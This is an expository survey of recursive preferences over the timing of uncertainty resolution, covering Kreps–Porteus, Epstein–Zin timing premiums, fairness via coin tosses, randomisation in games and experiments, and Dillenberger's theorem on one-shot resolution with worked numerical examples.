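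Kreps and Porteus's agent keeps to its plans because it folds back. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) extends the agent's preferences to whole strategies and shows that it can find its best strategy by working backwards with the same functions that represent its preferences. Standard dynamic programming results then apply, including results on when there is a best strategy that requires no memory of the past.

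### Is it a taste for news, or a use for it?

Early news can be useful because it helps people plan. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe a woman who may get a promotion and a large rise several years from now. If she learns the decision today, she can spend more now by saving less or borrowing. If she has to wait, spending more now risks leaving her in debt. An expected-utility maximiser would therefore want to know early. If she had no savings and couldn't borrow, the news couldn't change what she spends. A Kreps–Porteus agent could still strictly prefer to know early, which Ergin and Sarver call an *intrinsic* preference for timing.

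Someone who prefers early resolution may be doing something that the economist doesn't see, such as choosing furniture that suits a richer or a poorer future, or preparing herself mentally. Ergin and Sarver show that, under their axioms, any preference for early resolution can be represented as if the person took a hidden action between the two stages of the lottery. Kreps and Porteus offered a similar interpretation of their own model in 1979, and Machina did so for a somewhat larger class of preferences in 1984.

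Suppose the convex agent in the coin example secretly chooses a level of effort θ after today's news and before tomorrow's. This effort multiplies its later utility by θ but also subtracts 25θ². If the agent expects a later utility of v, its best effort is v/50, which leaves it with a net v²/100, the convex h in the table. If the coin lands today and the agent learns that it will get 100, it chooses an effort of 2 and nets 200 − 100 = 100. If it learns that it will get 0, it makes no effort and nets 0. The average is 50. If the coin lands tomorrow, the agent must choose its effort before it knows the result, so it chooses 1 and nets 50 − 25 = 25 on average.

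This agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and it accepts reduction once the outcomes are described as including its effort, but an observer who sees only the coin would say that it rejects reduction. A preference for early news is therefore weak evidence of recursive preferences unless we have ruled out hidden uses for the news. A preference for late news is harder to explain this way, because an agent that simply chooses its best action could always ignore what it had learned.

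The hidden action in Kreps and Porteus's case, like effort here, never changes how the agent ranks later lotteries, but in Machina's case it can. Ergin and Sarver's example is a student who buys a house near one of two schools, either before or after learning which school will admit her. Suppose she values the better school at 10 if she lives near it and 6 if she doesn't, and the other school at 5 if she lives near it and 1 if she doesn't. At even odds, either house is worth 5.5 if she has to buy first, but she can expect 7.5 if she hears first. If she buys first and her chance of the better school is p, the house near that school is worth 1 + 9p and the other house is worth 5 + p. The value of her prospects is the larger of the two, so its graph bends at even odds, whereas under expected utility it would be a straight line. She can therefore appear to violate independence over lotteries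 that resolve late, too.

The reason for the preference matters for policy. If students want to know their schools before buying houses, the authority that assigns places can help by running the same procedure sooner. If they dislike the work of ranking schools that may be unavailable, running it sooner won't help, but letting them choose in turn might.

### Separating patience from caution

Most economists who use recursive preferences do so to separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time, not because they think people crave news. In the standard model, an agent judges consumption by the expected sum of its discounted utility at each date, so the curvature of one utility function determines both dislikes. But someone could reasonably hate gambling and not much mind a lean year before a rich one.

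Epstein and Zin's 1989 formula uses two parameters:

$$U_t=\Big[(1-\beta)\,c_t^{\,\rho}+\beta\,\big(E_t[U_{t+1}^{\,\alpha}]\big)^{\rho/\alpha}\Big]^{1/\rho}.$$

The agent first uses α to replace its uncertain future utility with a certainty equivalent, then uses ρ to combine this with today's consumption c. The weight β measures patience. Relative risk aversion, which measures dislike of gambles over a given share of wealth, is 1 − α. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willingly the agent moves consumption from one date to another, is 1/(1 − ρ). If α equals ρ, the formula reduces to the standard model.

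The agent prefers early resolution exactly when its risk aversion is greater than the reciprocal of this elasticity, so when α is less than ρ. The rule about curvature explains why, and the case of positive α is the easiest to see. Let v be the expectation of future utility raised to the power α. In the same units, utility today is

$$\big((1-\beta)c^{\rho}+\beta v^{\rho/\alpha}\big)^{\alpha/\rho},$$

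which is convex in v if α is below ρ and concave if α is above it. So an economist who chooses a risk aversion and an elasticity has also chosen an attitude to news, and has no third parameter with which to adjust it.

### How much would the agent pay?

In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (2014), Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki calculated what this attitude is worth in models that economists use. Their main case is Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron's 2004 model of asset prices. It explains why shares have earned so much more than safe assets by assuming that small changes in consumption growth persist for years and that the agent has Epstein–Zin preferences.

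Epstein and colleagues consider a deal in which this agent gives up a fixed share of its consumption, now and at every later date, to have all the uncertainty about its lifetime consumption resolved next month. The *timing premium* is the largest share the agent would give up. The uncertainty is about consumption itself, so the agent can't use what it learns to save or borrow.

If the elasticity is 1 and volatility is constant, the premium has a closed form:

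$$\pi^*=1-\exp\!\left[\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\beta^2\sigma^2}{1-\beta^2}\left(1+\frac{\varphi^2\beta^2}{(1-a\beta)^2}\right)\right].$$

Here σ is the monthly volatility of consumption growth, φ is the relative size of shocks to the underlying growth rate, and a is the persistence of those shocks. With Bansal and Yaron's values and risk aversion of 10, the premium is 27%. Most of this comes from the persistent shocks to the growth rate. Removing them by setting φ to zero reduces the last bracket from about 4.7 to 1 and the premium to under 7%.

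Bansal and Yaron use an elasticity of 1.5, which raises the premium to 29%, or to 31% if volatility also varies over time. With a risk aversion of 7.5, the figures are 23% and 24%. Models in which the agent fears rare economic disasters give 18% if disasters occur independently and 42% if the danger of disaster persists. Bansal and Yaron's agent would give up roughly half its consumption to eliminate the risk, so learning the outcome early is worth about half as much to it as eliminating the risk.

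Epstein and colleagues find such numbers implausible and question why anyone should give up a quarter of their consumption for news they "can't even use". They concede that they are relying on introspection and that others may disagree. Introspection is still a fair test, since economists already reject high values of risk aversion on the same kind of evidence.

Anxiety about waiting can't explain why an agent with recursive utility cares when a risk is settled. Someone who suffers while waiting should demand more to bear a risk the longer the wait, so their willingness to bear the same risk would change as the date approached. Recursive utility excludes this form of dynamic inconsistency. Hidden planning could explain the preference, but Epstein and colleagues want a concrete account of plans that could be worth so much.

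Gul's disappointment-averse formula makes the problem worse. Epstein and colleagues find premiums about twice as large as with ordinary Epstein–Zin preferences when growth rates are independent and both formulas are calibrated to the same attitude to a single month's risk. In their version, the agent would not care when a single coin toss took place. The premium arises because settling the risk early also replaces many small pieces of news with one.

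### Why not make the agent indifferent to timing?

In Epstein and Zin's formula, an agent is indifferent to timing only if α equals ρ, which again ties risk aversion to the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Another approach is to replace the uncertain consumption at each date with its certainty equivalent, as seen from today, and then apply the agent's attitude to time to those sure amounts. This separates the attitude to risk from the attitude to time. Only the probabilities of consumption at each date matter, so the agent doesn't care when it learns the outcome, but it may not keep to its plans.

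Suppose an agent is neutral to risk but prefers even consumption over time, so it values a plan by adding the square roots of expected consumption in each of the next two years. A fair coin is tossed before the first year. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets nothing in the first year and 100 in the second. If it lands heads, the agent can choose either 45 in each year, or 100 in the first and nothing in the second.

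Before the toss, the agent plans on the lopsided stream, because its expected consumption of 50 in each year is worth 14.1, while the even stream's expected consumption of 22.5 and 72.5 is worth 13.3. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent prefers the even stream, because 45 in each year is worth 13.4 and the lopsided stream is worth only 10. It had planned to balance consumption after heads against consumption after tails, but tails is no longer possible.

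No known model guarantees all three of dynamic consistency, indifference to when risk is resolved, and separate attitudes to risk and time, although they can hold together in particular portfolio problems. Epstein has always regarded the timing premium as a drawback of separating the two attitudes, and his calculations with Farhi and Strzalecki show how large the premium can be.

Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, points out that persistence affects such an agent in two opposing ways. In one gamble, a single coin toss at date 1 fixes consumption permanently at 1 or 0. In another, a new coin toss decides between 1 and 0 in every period. The standard additive agent is indifferent because both gambles give the same chances at each date. A recursive agent learns everything early with the single toss, which it may like,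 but the repeated tosses spread its risk. Stanca calls an agent *correlation averse* if spreading the risk matters more to it, so that it prefers the repeated tosses.

Stanca proves that, for agents that prefer early resolution at every discount factor, correlation aversion is equivalent to increasing relative risk aversion in the function they apply to future utility. The usual Epstein–Zin preferences meet this condition. This changes the explanation of the high return on shares in Bansal and Yaron's model. On Stanca's account, the agent demands that return because it dislikes persistent risk, even though it likes the information that persistence brings. He also finds that, at standard parameters, the agent would give up an unreasonably large fraction of its wealth to remove all persistence from consumption growth, which parallels the objection to the timing premium. He proposes a more flexible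 function that partly separates risk aversion from the preference for early resolution.

### What do people choose?

Brown and Kim (2014), in *Do Individuals Have Preferences Used in Macro-Finance Models?*, measured subjects' attitudes to risk, time and substitution between dates, and their choices between early and late resolution. Most subjects preferred early resolution, and most had a risk aversion above the reciprocal of their elasticity of substitution, as the theory requires for that preference. When Brown and Kim sorted subjects into types, those that Epstein and Zin's formula predicts will prefer early resolution chose it with a probability 20% to 50% higher.

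The formula seems to do well here, but Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, object to experiments that pay in money, because money that arrives on a given date is income, and people can plan around income. They therefore paid 61 participants in Berlin partly in leisure. After an introductory session in the laboratory, each participant returned one week later and again four weeks after that. Participants divided each 90-minute return session between watching YouTube and a deliberately dull task of moving sliders on a screen.

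In an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer, a coin toss decided whether a participant would spend most of the last session watching videos or working on a slider task. The coin could be tossed at the end of the first session or at the start of the last, five weeks later. By varying the amount of work in the middle session, they measured how much video time each participant would give up to have the coin tossed early.

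The average premium was 4.5% of total consumption, and the median was zero. About 59% of participants had premiums below 2% and were roughly indifferent to timing, 26% had premiums between 2% and 10%, and 15% had premiums above 10%. Nobody strongly preferred late news. Because the stakes were small and covered only a few weeks, these results can't refute a 30% premium on a lifetime of consumption, but they don't support it.

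The participants' other choices are more damaging to the theory. Meissner and Pfeiffer used them to estimate each person's α, β and ρ, then calculated the premium that Epstein and Zin's formula predicts from these values. The predictions had no significant correlation with the premiums people revealed. In the published version, which has the same title, Meissner and Pfeiffer (2022) report an average premium of about 5% and a negative correlation. So some people do want early news, but apparently not for the reason in the formula. Brown and Kim's result conflicts with this, but Meissner and Pfeiffer's design is the better test of whether people value early news for its own sake, although 61 people is a small sample from which to estimate three parameters each.

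Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. Many people at risk of a disease decline to learn their test results even though the results would be useful. In *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024) re-examined well-known records of when a manager, Harold Zuercher, replaced bus engines. Replacing an engine costs money now but settles earlier whether the engine will fail. Their estimates suggest that Zuercher preferred late resolution, and they reject the hypothesis that he had standard preferences. The estimates cover only one man and depend on fitting a particular family of formulas to decisions in which information also had practical uses. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may want good news early and bad news late.

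The result hardest to reconcile with Kreps and Porteus's model comes from Nielsen (2020), *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*. Subjects who faced a compound lottery preferred to delay its resolution, while those who faced an information structure, meaning a choice of when and how to learn, preferred to learn early. Subjects were willing to pay for information in one treatment and to pay to avoid it in the other. According to an abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*, the treatments differ in that the outcome has already been determined in the information structure but not in the compound lottery.

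Kreps and Porteus's formula depends only on payoffs, probabilities and dates. If the dates are when the agent learns something, both treatments can present the same temporal lottery, so no choice of h makes the agent want to hear early in one and late in the other. If the dates are when chance determines the outcome, the information structure has no uncertainty left to resolve, and subjects given that structure should not have cared when they heard.

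## Can such an agent strictly prefer a coin toss to either of its results?

Under both expected utility and Gul's formula, a lottery never has a higher value than its best outcome. But some agents prefer a lottery to getting any of its outcomes for sure, usually because they want to be fair.

### One treat and two children

Machina gave the standard example in 1989. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them directly. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then points out that she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she agrees, whichever child loses the next toss can make the same request. Machina expects the mother to reply that the boy has had his chance.

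Under expected utility, a toss between two equally good results is as good as either. Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 against John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, as Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) explain in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. Dekel and colleagues point out that the mother's dilemma looks worse if she slightly favours her daughter. She may still prefer the toss, but if her son wins it, she would then rather give her daughter the treat.

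A simple formula with this property comes from Scott Garrabrant's posts on *geometric rationality*, which the post *unpacking geometric rationality* (2025) explains. Two parties acting together measure their expected utilities relative to what each could get alone, multiply them, and choose the option with the largest product. This is John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. The approach is called geometric because maximising the product also maximises the geometric mean.

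Suppose the child who gets the treat has utility 1 and the other has utility 0. Giving it to either child for certain scores 1 × 0 = 0. An even toss gives each child an expected utility of 1/2, so it scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the daughter's chance is p, the score is p(1 − p), which is highest at even odds.

An aggregator that applies this formula only to what can still happen will compare 0 with 1/4 after every toss, and will always want another. One that applies it to the whole tree will stop after the first toss, because tossing again whenever the daughter wins would lower her overall chance to 1/4 and raise her brother's to 3/4. That scores only 3/16, less than the 1/4 from a single toss. Bradley and Stefánsson cite the same odds as their reason for not tossing again. But this is resolute choice, so the aggregator has to remember the first toss. *unpacking geometric rationality* accepts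 this, and warns that an agent that forgets which mixture it is carrying out can end up paying a bookmaker to switch.

### What folding back does to the toss

A recursive agent has separable preferences, so its ranking of the remaining options doesn't depend on a toss that is already over. How it values the toss depends on whether the toss is resolved in its own stage.

Suppose the coin lands at the first stage and the mother hands over the treat at the second. The daughter gets it on heads and the son gets it on tails. The two results are equally good, so by compound independence we can replace "son" with "daughter" in the tails branch without changing the value of the toss. The daughter now gets the treat however the coin lands. The toss is therefore as good as giving her the treat outright, whatever the odds and whatever formula the mother uses.

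Suppose a machine picks a child at random and delivers the treat in one step, so the whole lottery takes place in the last stage. Compound independence doesn't restrict how a last-stage lottery compares with a sure outcome, so the mother may strictly prefer the machine to giving the treat to either child. But under time neutrality the machine is exactly as good as the coin, which she doesn't strictly prefer, so she can strictly prefer the machine only if she drops time neutrality.

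The question doesn't arise when outcomes are sums of money, because two equally good sums are the same sum. For other outcomes, Dillenberger derives from Segal's conditions that the independence axiom must hold at least when comparing two sure outcomes. The mother violates this principle, but she needn't be confused about probabilities. Simon Grant's *Subjective Probability without Monotonicity* (1995), whose subtitle refers to "Machina's Mom", characterises agents with consistent probabilities whose preferences satisfy neither independence nor monotonicity.

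Folding back gives the mother no reason to grant her son's request, because once a coin has landed in its own stage, another toss of the same kind is worth no more to her than the result she already has. But the first toss was worth no more than that either, so she had no reason to make it. The machine avoids this problem only if its choice is final. If she sees the choice and can still run the machine again before it delivers, she will, because the earlier run no longer affects her preferences. If she foresaw this, running it again would not change her plan, but it would still give her son a second chance.

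This seems to miss what she cared about. Parents toss coins in front of their children so that everyone can see that the process is fair, but the recursive mother values only the machine, not the visible coin. The geometric aggregator illustrates the drawback. Suppose it can also offer a compromise, such as a biscuit each, that is worth 0.4 to each child.

| Option | Score if settled in one go | Score if the coin lands first, folded back |
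| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat to one child | 0 | 0 |
| Even toss for the treat | 0.25 | 0 |
| A biscuit each | 0.16 | 0.16 |

If the coin lands first, the recursive aggregator chooses the biscuits. But the toss gives each child an expected utility of 0.5, so the aggregator, which is supposed to act for both children, turns down an option they would both have preferred.

Bradley and Stefánsson reach a similar conclusion with three people. A planner can give a good to one person outright, or toss a coin between the other two at a small loss to the winner. After the toss, it would be more efficient to give the good to the first person, so a planner who folds back never tosses. They consider rejecting reduction here but find the result too pessimistic, because people often use coins successfully to share things fairly. On their view, a chance is a benefit to the person who has it, and the planner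 would destroy that benefit by ignoring the result of the toss. They therefore give up separability in the fairness case, although they prefer to give up reduction in Allais's. Writing "after a fair toss" into the outcome would keep separability formally, but the planner's choice would still depend on the past.

It is less clear whether real parents and children behave this way. In *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, Trautmann and Wakker (2010) consider a device that offers a person either a whole pie or none of it, with equal probability. Whatever the person isn't offered goes to someone else, but if the person rejects the offer, both get nothing. Someone who cares about the process may accept none of the pie because they had a fair chance of getting all of it. Trautmann and Wakker think it more likely that people judge the process before the draw and the outcome after it, and so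 change their minds. Separate experiments supported each of these two claims, but Trautmann and Wakker knew of none that had tested both together.

### Mixing lotteries that are already risky

A recursive agent can satisfy all three of Segal's conditions and still like mixing, provided the options it mixes are risky. Its preferences are *quasi-concave* if a mixture of two lotteries is always at least as good as the worse of the two. Dillenberger shows that if an agent always prefers one-shot resolution, its preferences over single-stage lotteries must be quasi-concave.

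If a coin toss picks between lotteries P and Q before either is resolved, folding back replaces each lottery with its certainty equivalent, so the two-stage lottery is worth at least the smaller of the two certainty equivalents. An agent that prefers one-shot resolution likes the single-stage mixture at least as much as the two-stage lottery, and therefore at least as much as the worse of P and Q.

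This allows a strict preference for mixing but doesn't require one. Gul's agent, like any agent that satisfies betweenness, is indifferent to mixing equally good lotteries. In 2010 Dillenberger left open whether an agent with continuous preferences that respect stochastic dominance could always prefer one-shot resolution without satisfying betweenness. *Cautious expected utility*, which he later developed with Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and Pietro Ortoleva, shows that it can. In this model, the agent has several utility functions, calculates a lottery's certainty equivalent under each, and values the lottery at the lowest.

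Suppose the agent has two utility functions. The "plain" function equals the amount of money. The "bent" function counts each unit of money twice up to 100, once from 100 to 300, and twice above 300. Lottery P pays 300 with a 75% chance and nothing otherwise. Lottery Q pays 400 with a one-third chance and 100 otherwise.

| Prospect | Plain function | Bent function | Value to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
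| P | 225 | 200 | 200 |
| Q | 200 | 233.3 | 200 |
| Even mixture of P and Q in one draw | 212.5 | 216.7 | 212.5 |
| Coin first, then P or Q | folded back | folded back | 200 |

P does badly under the bent function and Q under the plain one, so mixing them offsets the weakness of each. But the agent gains only if the coin and the lotteries resolve at the same time. If it sees the coin first, it ends up holding P or Q, each worth 200, and gains nothing.

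In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) use preferences like these to explain why people sometimes choose differently from the same options. They assume that people choose the best available mixture, which implies that adding an option can make another more likely to be chosen. Offered P or a sure 205, our agent always takes the 205. If we add Q, its best choice is to take P with probability 4/7 and Q otherwise, which is worth 214.3. The agent now sometimes chooses P because Q complements it. In most other models of random choice, adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

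### Mixed strategies in games

Coin tosses also matter in game theory. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and many games have such an equilibrium only if players may use *mixed strategies*, which choose an action at random. A player who accepts reduction but strictly dislikes mixing will always prefer one of her actions to a mixture. With such players, a game has no equilibrium unless it has one in which both choose a definite action.

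Dekel and colleagues asked what happens if the players keep compound independence and drop reduction. The answer depends on which coin a player imagines landing first, even though neither player sees the other's action before choosing.

Suppose the agent and another player each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 300 if they match. The other player shows heads half the time, so either choice gives the agent an even chance of winning 300. Under Gul's formula with b = 1, that chance is worth 100 to her.

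If she thinks of her own coin as landing first, she faces an even chance of 300 whichever way it lands, so every mixed strategy is worth exactly 100. More generally, under this view, any mixture of a player's best actions is also a best reply. Dekel and colleagues prove that an equilibrium then always exists. The players also stick to it, because none of them has a reason to ignore her coin once it has landed.

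Suppose she thinks of his coin as landing first. Her value is 100 if she always shows heads or if she shows heads exactly half the time. But if she shows heads three quarters of the time, her last-stage lottery is worth 180 when he has shown heads and 42.9 when he has shown tails, and folding these back gives only 88.6. Her only best replies are therefore always showing heads, always showing tails, and showing each exactly half the time.

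Such gaps matter because the usual proof that an equilibrium exists requires any mixture of best replies to be a best reply. Dekel and colleagues show that a player who treats her own coin toss as coming last meets this requirement in every game only if she maximises expected utility. The heads-or-tails game still has an equilibrium in which both players mix evenly, but Dekel and colleagues construct another game that has no equilibrium. In that game, the opponent will mix only if the player chooses one of her actions exactly half the time, but her best replies use that action either never or at least three quarters of the time. They don't know whether every departure from expected utility would rule out an equilibrium in some game.

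A recursive player can therefore take part in a mixed equilibrium without strictly preferring to mix. But to predict the equilibrium, an economist has to know the order in which each player imagines the coins landing. The two orders give the same equilibria in every game only if the players maximise expected utility.

### A coin and an urn

Order also matters when the odds are unknown. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which between 30 and 70 are red and the rest black. An agent wins 100 if it correctly guesses the colour of a drawn ball. If it uses the multiple-priors rule and utility equals money, a bet on either colour is worth 30, because the chance of winning could be as low as 30%. Howard Raiffa suggested in 1961 that such an agent should toss a coin to choose its colour, which gives it a 50% chance of winning regardless of the urn's contents.

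A recursive agent gets this benefit only if the coin toss comes last. If the ball is drawn first, the coin still gives an even chance of a match, so each branch and the whole gamble are worth 50. If the coin is tossed first, the agent is left with an ordinary bet on red or black, so the whole gamble is worth 30. Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey proved in 2016 that dynamic consistency makes an agent indifferent to tossing the coin first, although it may strictly prefer to toss it last.

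In other models, whether the coin helps depends on what the agent believes. Kota Saito's (2015) agent has a degree of belief that randomising removes the effect of the unknown odds, and an observer can infer this degree from its choices. In Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang's model (2020), the coin's value depends on how the agent thinks nature settles the odds, and tossing the coin first may help somewhat. Bradley and Stefánsson note that an agent that values the coin in this way should avoid learning the result too soon.

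### Do people choose to randomise?

Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same question several times in a row, after telling them they would. A large majority still gave different answers at least once. They can't have forgotten their earlier answers, so at least some of them probably varied their answers on purpose.

In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen presented twenty repetitions of each choice at once, which left no time for a change of mood. Many subjects mixed their answers both in games and in individual decisions, and those who mixed in one setting tended to mix in others. A sizeable fraction mixed in every setting, even when one option stochastically dominated the other.

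Agents that meet Segal's conditions respect dominance, so they would never mix in a dominated option. Some subjects who did so changed their behaviour when the experimenters intervened, which suggests a mistake or a habit more than a preference. Agranov and colleagues find that most preference-based models can't explain their results.

*Deliberately Stochastic* also describes a study with higher stakes, in which university applicants submitted several rankings of universities at the same time, knowing that a random draw would decide which one counted. A significant fraction submitted conflicting rankings even where they had no strategic reason to, and these applicants were more likely to express a preference for randomising.

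In a joint experiment with Shunto Kobayashi, Lucia (2024) found that people who make Allais's common-ratio choices are also much more likely to want to randomise, a link that leading models fail to predict. Gul's formula explains the choices but not the wish to randomise.

It isn't clear how far this counts against folding back. When a subject answers P in some repetitions and Q in others, a random draw picks one of the answers, and the experimenter plays that lottery. A subject with the two utility functions above values the mixed answers at 200, the same as P or Q alone, if they treat the draw as a separate stage, but at 212.5 if they treat the draw and the lottery as a single event. A recursive agent can therefore have a reason to mix its answers, but only if it doesn't count the experimenter's draw as a stage.

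## When does an agent want all its uncertainty settled at once?

The agent in the running example would rather have its gamble settled in one draw than in two. Dillenberger says an agent has a *preference for one-shot resolution of uncertainty* if it never prefers a compound lottery to the single-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. This is different from wanting early news. His example is an anxious student who wants her exam grade as soon as possible, but would rather wait for the whole grade than hear her mark on each question separately. Assuming time neutrality removes her impatience but not her dislike of hearing the grade in pieces.

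An agent that meets Segal's conditions uses V, its formula for single-stage lotteries, to value every tree. We should therefore be able to tell from its choices among single-stage lotteries whether it prefers one-shot resolution, and Dillenberger found the property that determines this.

### What a sure sum loses in a mixture

The property is *negative certainty independence*. If a lottery is at least as good as a sure sum, then mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves the first mixture at least as good as the second. This is the independence axiom limited to cases where the lottery is at least as good as the sure sum, so a sure sum that is preferred to a lottery need not stay preferred after mixing. The idea is that a sure sum may owe some of its appeal to being certain, and it loses that part of its appeal in a mixture.

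In Allais's common-ratio choices, if an agent with this property prefers the 80% chance of 4,000 to the sure 3,000, it must also prefer the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. An agent that takes the sure 3,000 may prefer either option in the other choice. The property therefore permits the majority pattern and rules out the opposite one, which is rare. When John Conlisk repeated Allais's questions in 1989, 119 of 236 subjects violated expected utility, but only 16 of them showed the opposite pattern.

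Kahneman and Tversky called the special appeal of sure things the *certainty effect*. In *Certain and Uncertain Utility* (2009), Andreoni and Sprenger tested how quickly it fades by giving each of 134 students one of three hypothetical choices.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Share choosing the safer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million for sure | 99% chance of 50 million | 42.3% |
| 99% chance of 10 million | 98% chance of 50 million | 22.5% |
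| 98% chance of 10 million | 97% chance of 50 million | 31.0% |

Under expected utility, the share choosing the safer option shouldn't fall from one row to the next. It fell when there was no longer a sure thing (p = 0.046), and the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. With about 45 students per row, this is weak evidence, but it agrees with earlier experiments in which violations became much rarer once every option was uncertain.

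Andreoni and Sprenger model the effect with a separate utility function for sure sums, which makes preferences discontinuous at certainty and can lead the agent to choose a dominated option. Dillenberger keeps continuity and stochastic dominance because together they guarantee that every lottery has a well-defined certainty equivalent, which folding back requires.

### Dillenberger's theorem

Under Segal's conditions, an agent prefers one-shot resolution if and only if its ranking of single-stage lotteries satisfies negative certainty independence.

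To see why the property is sufficient, take a compound lottery that leads to p with probability λ and to r otherwise. Folding back turns it into a single draw between two sure sums, c(p) and c(r). We can now put the original lotteries back one at a time:

$$\lambda\,c(p)+(1-\lambda)\,c(r)\;\preceq\;\lambda\,p+(1-\lambda)\,c(r)\;\preceq\;\lambda\,p+(1-\lambda)\,r.$$

Since p is as good as c(p), negative certainty independence implies that replacing c(p) with p inside the mixture can't make the mixture worse. The same goes for replacing c(r) with r. The left-hand side is the compound lottery as the agent values it, and the right-hand side is its one-shot version. A compound lottery with more branches needs more replacements.

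In the running example, only the 80% gamble needs to be swapped for a sure amount, because the other branch already pays nothing for certain. The gamble is exactly as good as a sure 2,666.7. But a 25% chance of 2,666.7 is worth 381.0, while a 25% chance of the gamble, settled in a single draw, is worth 444.4. The 2,666.7 loses more value because it is no longer certain, whereas the gamble was uncertain to begin with.

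To see why the property is necessary, suppose it fails. Then some lottery p is at least as good as a sum x, but x mixed with another lottery q is better than p mixed with q. We can build a tree whose first stage leads to p with the same probability as in the mixture, and otherwise settles q immediately. Folding back replaces p with c(p), which is at least x, so the tree is at least as good as x mixed with q. The tree is therefore better than p mixed with q, which is its one-shot version.

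This construction also applies to losses, where Dillenberger acknowledges that negative certainty independence conflicts with some of the evidence. Kahneman and Tversky found that most people prefer an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, but prefer a 25% chance of losing 3,000 to a 20% chance of losing 4,000. A recursive agent with these preferences would rather face the 20% risk of losing 4,000 in two draws, with a 25% chance of reaching a second draw that carries an 80% chance of the loss, than in a single draw.

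Dillenberger slightly overstates the connection in suggesting that disliking gradual resolution and being prone to Allais's choices are the same thing. Negative certainty independence has to hold for every lottery, and an agent can make Allais's choices in the usual questionnaires but violate it for other lotteries.

### What is one draw worth?

The *gradual resolution premium* is the amount the agent would pay to replace a compound lottery with its one-shot version. In the running example it is 444.4 − 381.0, or about 63.5 after rounding. The ordinary risk premium is the amount the agent would pay to replace a lottery with its average payout. A 20% chance of 4,000 pays 800 on average, so the risk premium is 355.6. Together the two premiums come to about 419, which is what the agent would pay to replace the two-draw gamble with its average payout.

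The premium depends on how the draws divide the risk. If the agent still has a 20% chance overall but must get through two draws, each with a 44.7% chance of success, the gamble is worth only 331.8 and the premium rises to 112.7. More draws can raise the premium much further.

For prospects like these, Gul's formula gives a simple rule. Suppose the agent wins x only if it gets through one draw with probability q and another with probability s. Its values are

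$$\text{two draws: }\frac{qs\,x}{\big(1+b(1-q)\big)\big(1+b(1-s)\big)}\qquad\text{one draw: }\frac{qs\,x}{1+b(1-qs)}.$$

Multiplying out the brackets shows that the denominator for two draws exceeds the denominator for one draw by b(1 + b)(1 − q)(1 − s). For b > −1, this difference has the same sign as b. Shiri Artstein-Avidan and Dillenberger proved in 2010 that the pattern holds for all lotteries, so Gul's agent prefers one-shot resolution exactly when b is at least zero. If b is negative, the agent seeks elation and prefers to have its uncertainty settled gradually.

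### Most familiar formulas don't qualify

Rank-dependent utility is probably the best-known alternative to expected utility, and it can account for the choices in the Allais paradox. But Dillenberger shows that a rank-dependent agent satisfies negative certainty independence only if it maximises expected utility.

His counterexample is an agent that squares the probability of doing at least as well as each prize. It values a lottery over 0, 1 and 2 at the square of the lottery's chance of paying at least 1, plus the square of its chance of paying 2. The agent faces a compound lottery that is equally likely to pay 1 or to lead to a second lottery, which pays 2 with probability 1/√2 (about 70.7%) and otherwise nothing. The second lottery is worth ½ + ½ = 1, so both branches are worth 1, and so is the compound lottery.

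In a single draw, the agent has a 35.4% chance of 2, a 50% chance of 1 and a 14.6% chance of nothing. Its chance of getting at least 1 is 85.4%, so the draw's value is 0.854² + 0.354², which is about 0.853. The agent would pay to have this risk settled in two steps. When the agent folds back, the first step carries no risk because the agent is indifferent between the branches. In a single draw, by contrast, it gives the 14.6% chance of nothing a weight of 27%.

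An experiment modelled on the running example would not reveal this. If there is only one prize above zero, squaring the overall probability gives the same result as squaring each draw's probability and multiplying the squares, so the agent doesn't mind how many draws it faces. Segal had found conditions under which rank-dependent agents dislike splitting certain two-prize lotteries. This agent meets those conditions, but they don't carry over to three prizes.

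*Quadratic utility* values a lottery by assigning a number to each pair of prizes, weighting each number by the product of the two prizes' probabilities, and adding up the results. Dillenberger proves that it too satisfies the condition only when it reduces to expected utility.

The betweenness family, to which Gul's formula belongs, does better, but only in part. In these theories the utility of a prize depends on the value of the whole lottery, so V solves

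$$\sum_x p(x)\,u(x,V)=V.$$

If we think of V as a reference level, negative certainty independence means, roughly, that a lottery looks worst compared with its certainty equivalent when the reference level is the lottery's own value. Gul's utility function has a kink at that level, which separates disappointing prizes from elating ones. Now suppose u changes smoothly with both the prize and the reference level. The agent's aversion to a lottery still has to peak at the lottery's own value, and at a smooth peak the rate of change is zero. Dillenberger shows that if this holds for every lottery, u can't depend on the reference level, so preferences reduce to expected utility. An economist who wants a betweenness agent that dislikes piecemeal resolution therefore has to give up smooth preferences, a convenient assumption that most applied work makes.

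### Caution about one's own tastes

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) show in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* that an agent with continuous preferences that respect dominance satisfies negative certainty independence exactly when it values each lottery at the smallest certainty equivalent that its utility functions give. The agent that mixed P and Q valued lotteries this way.

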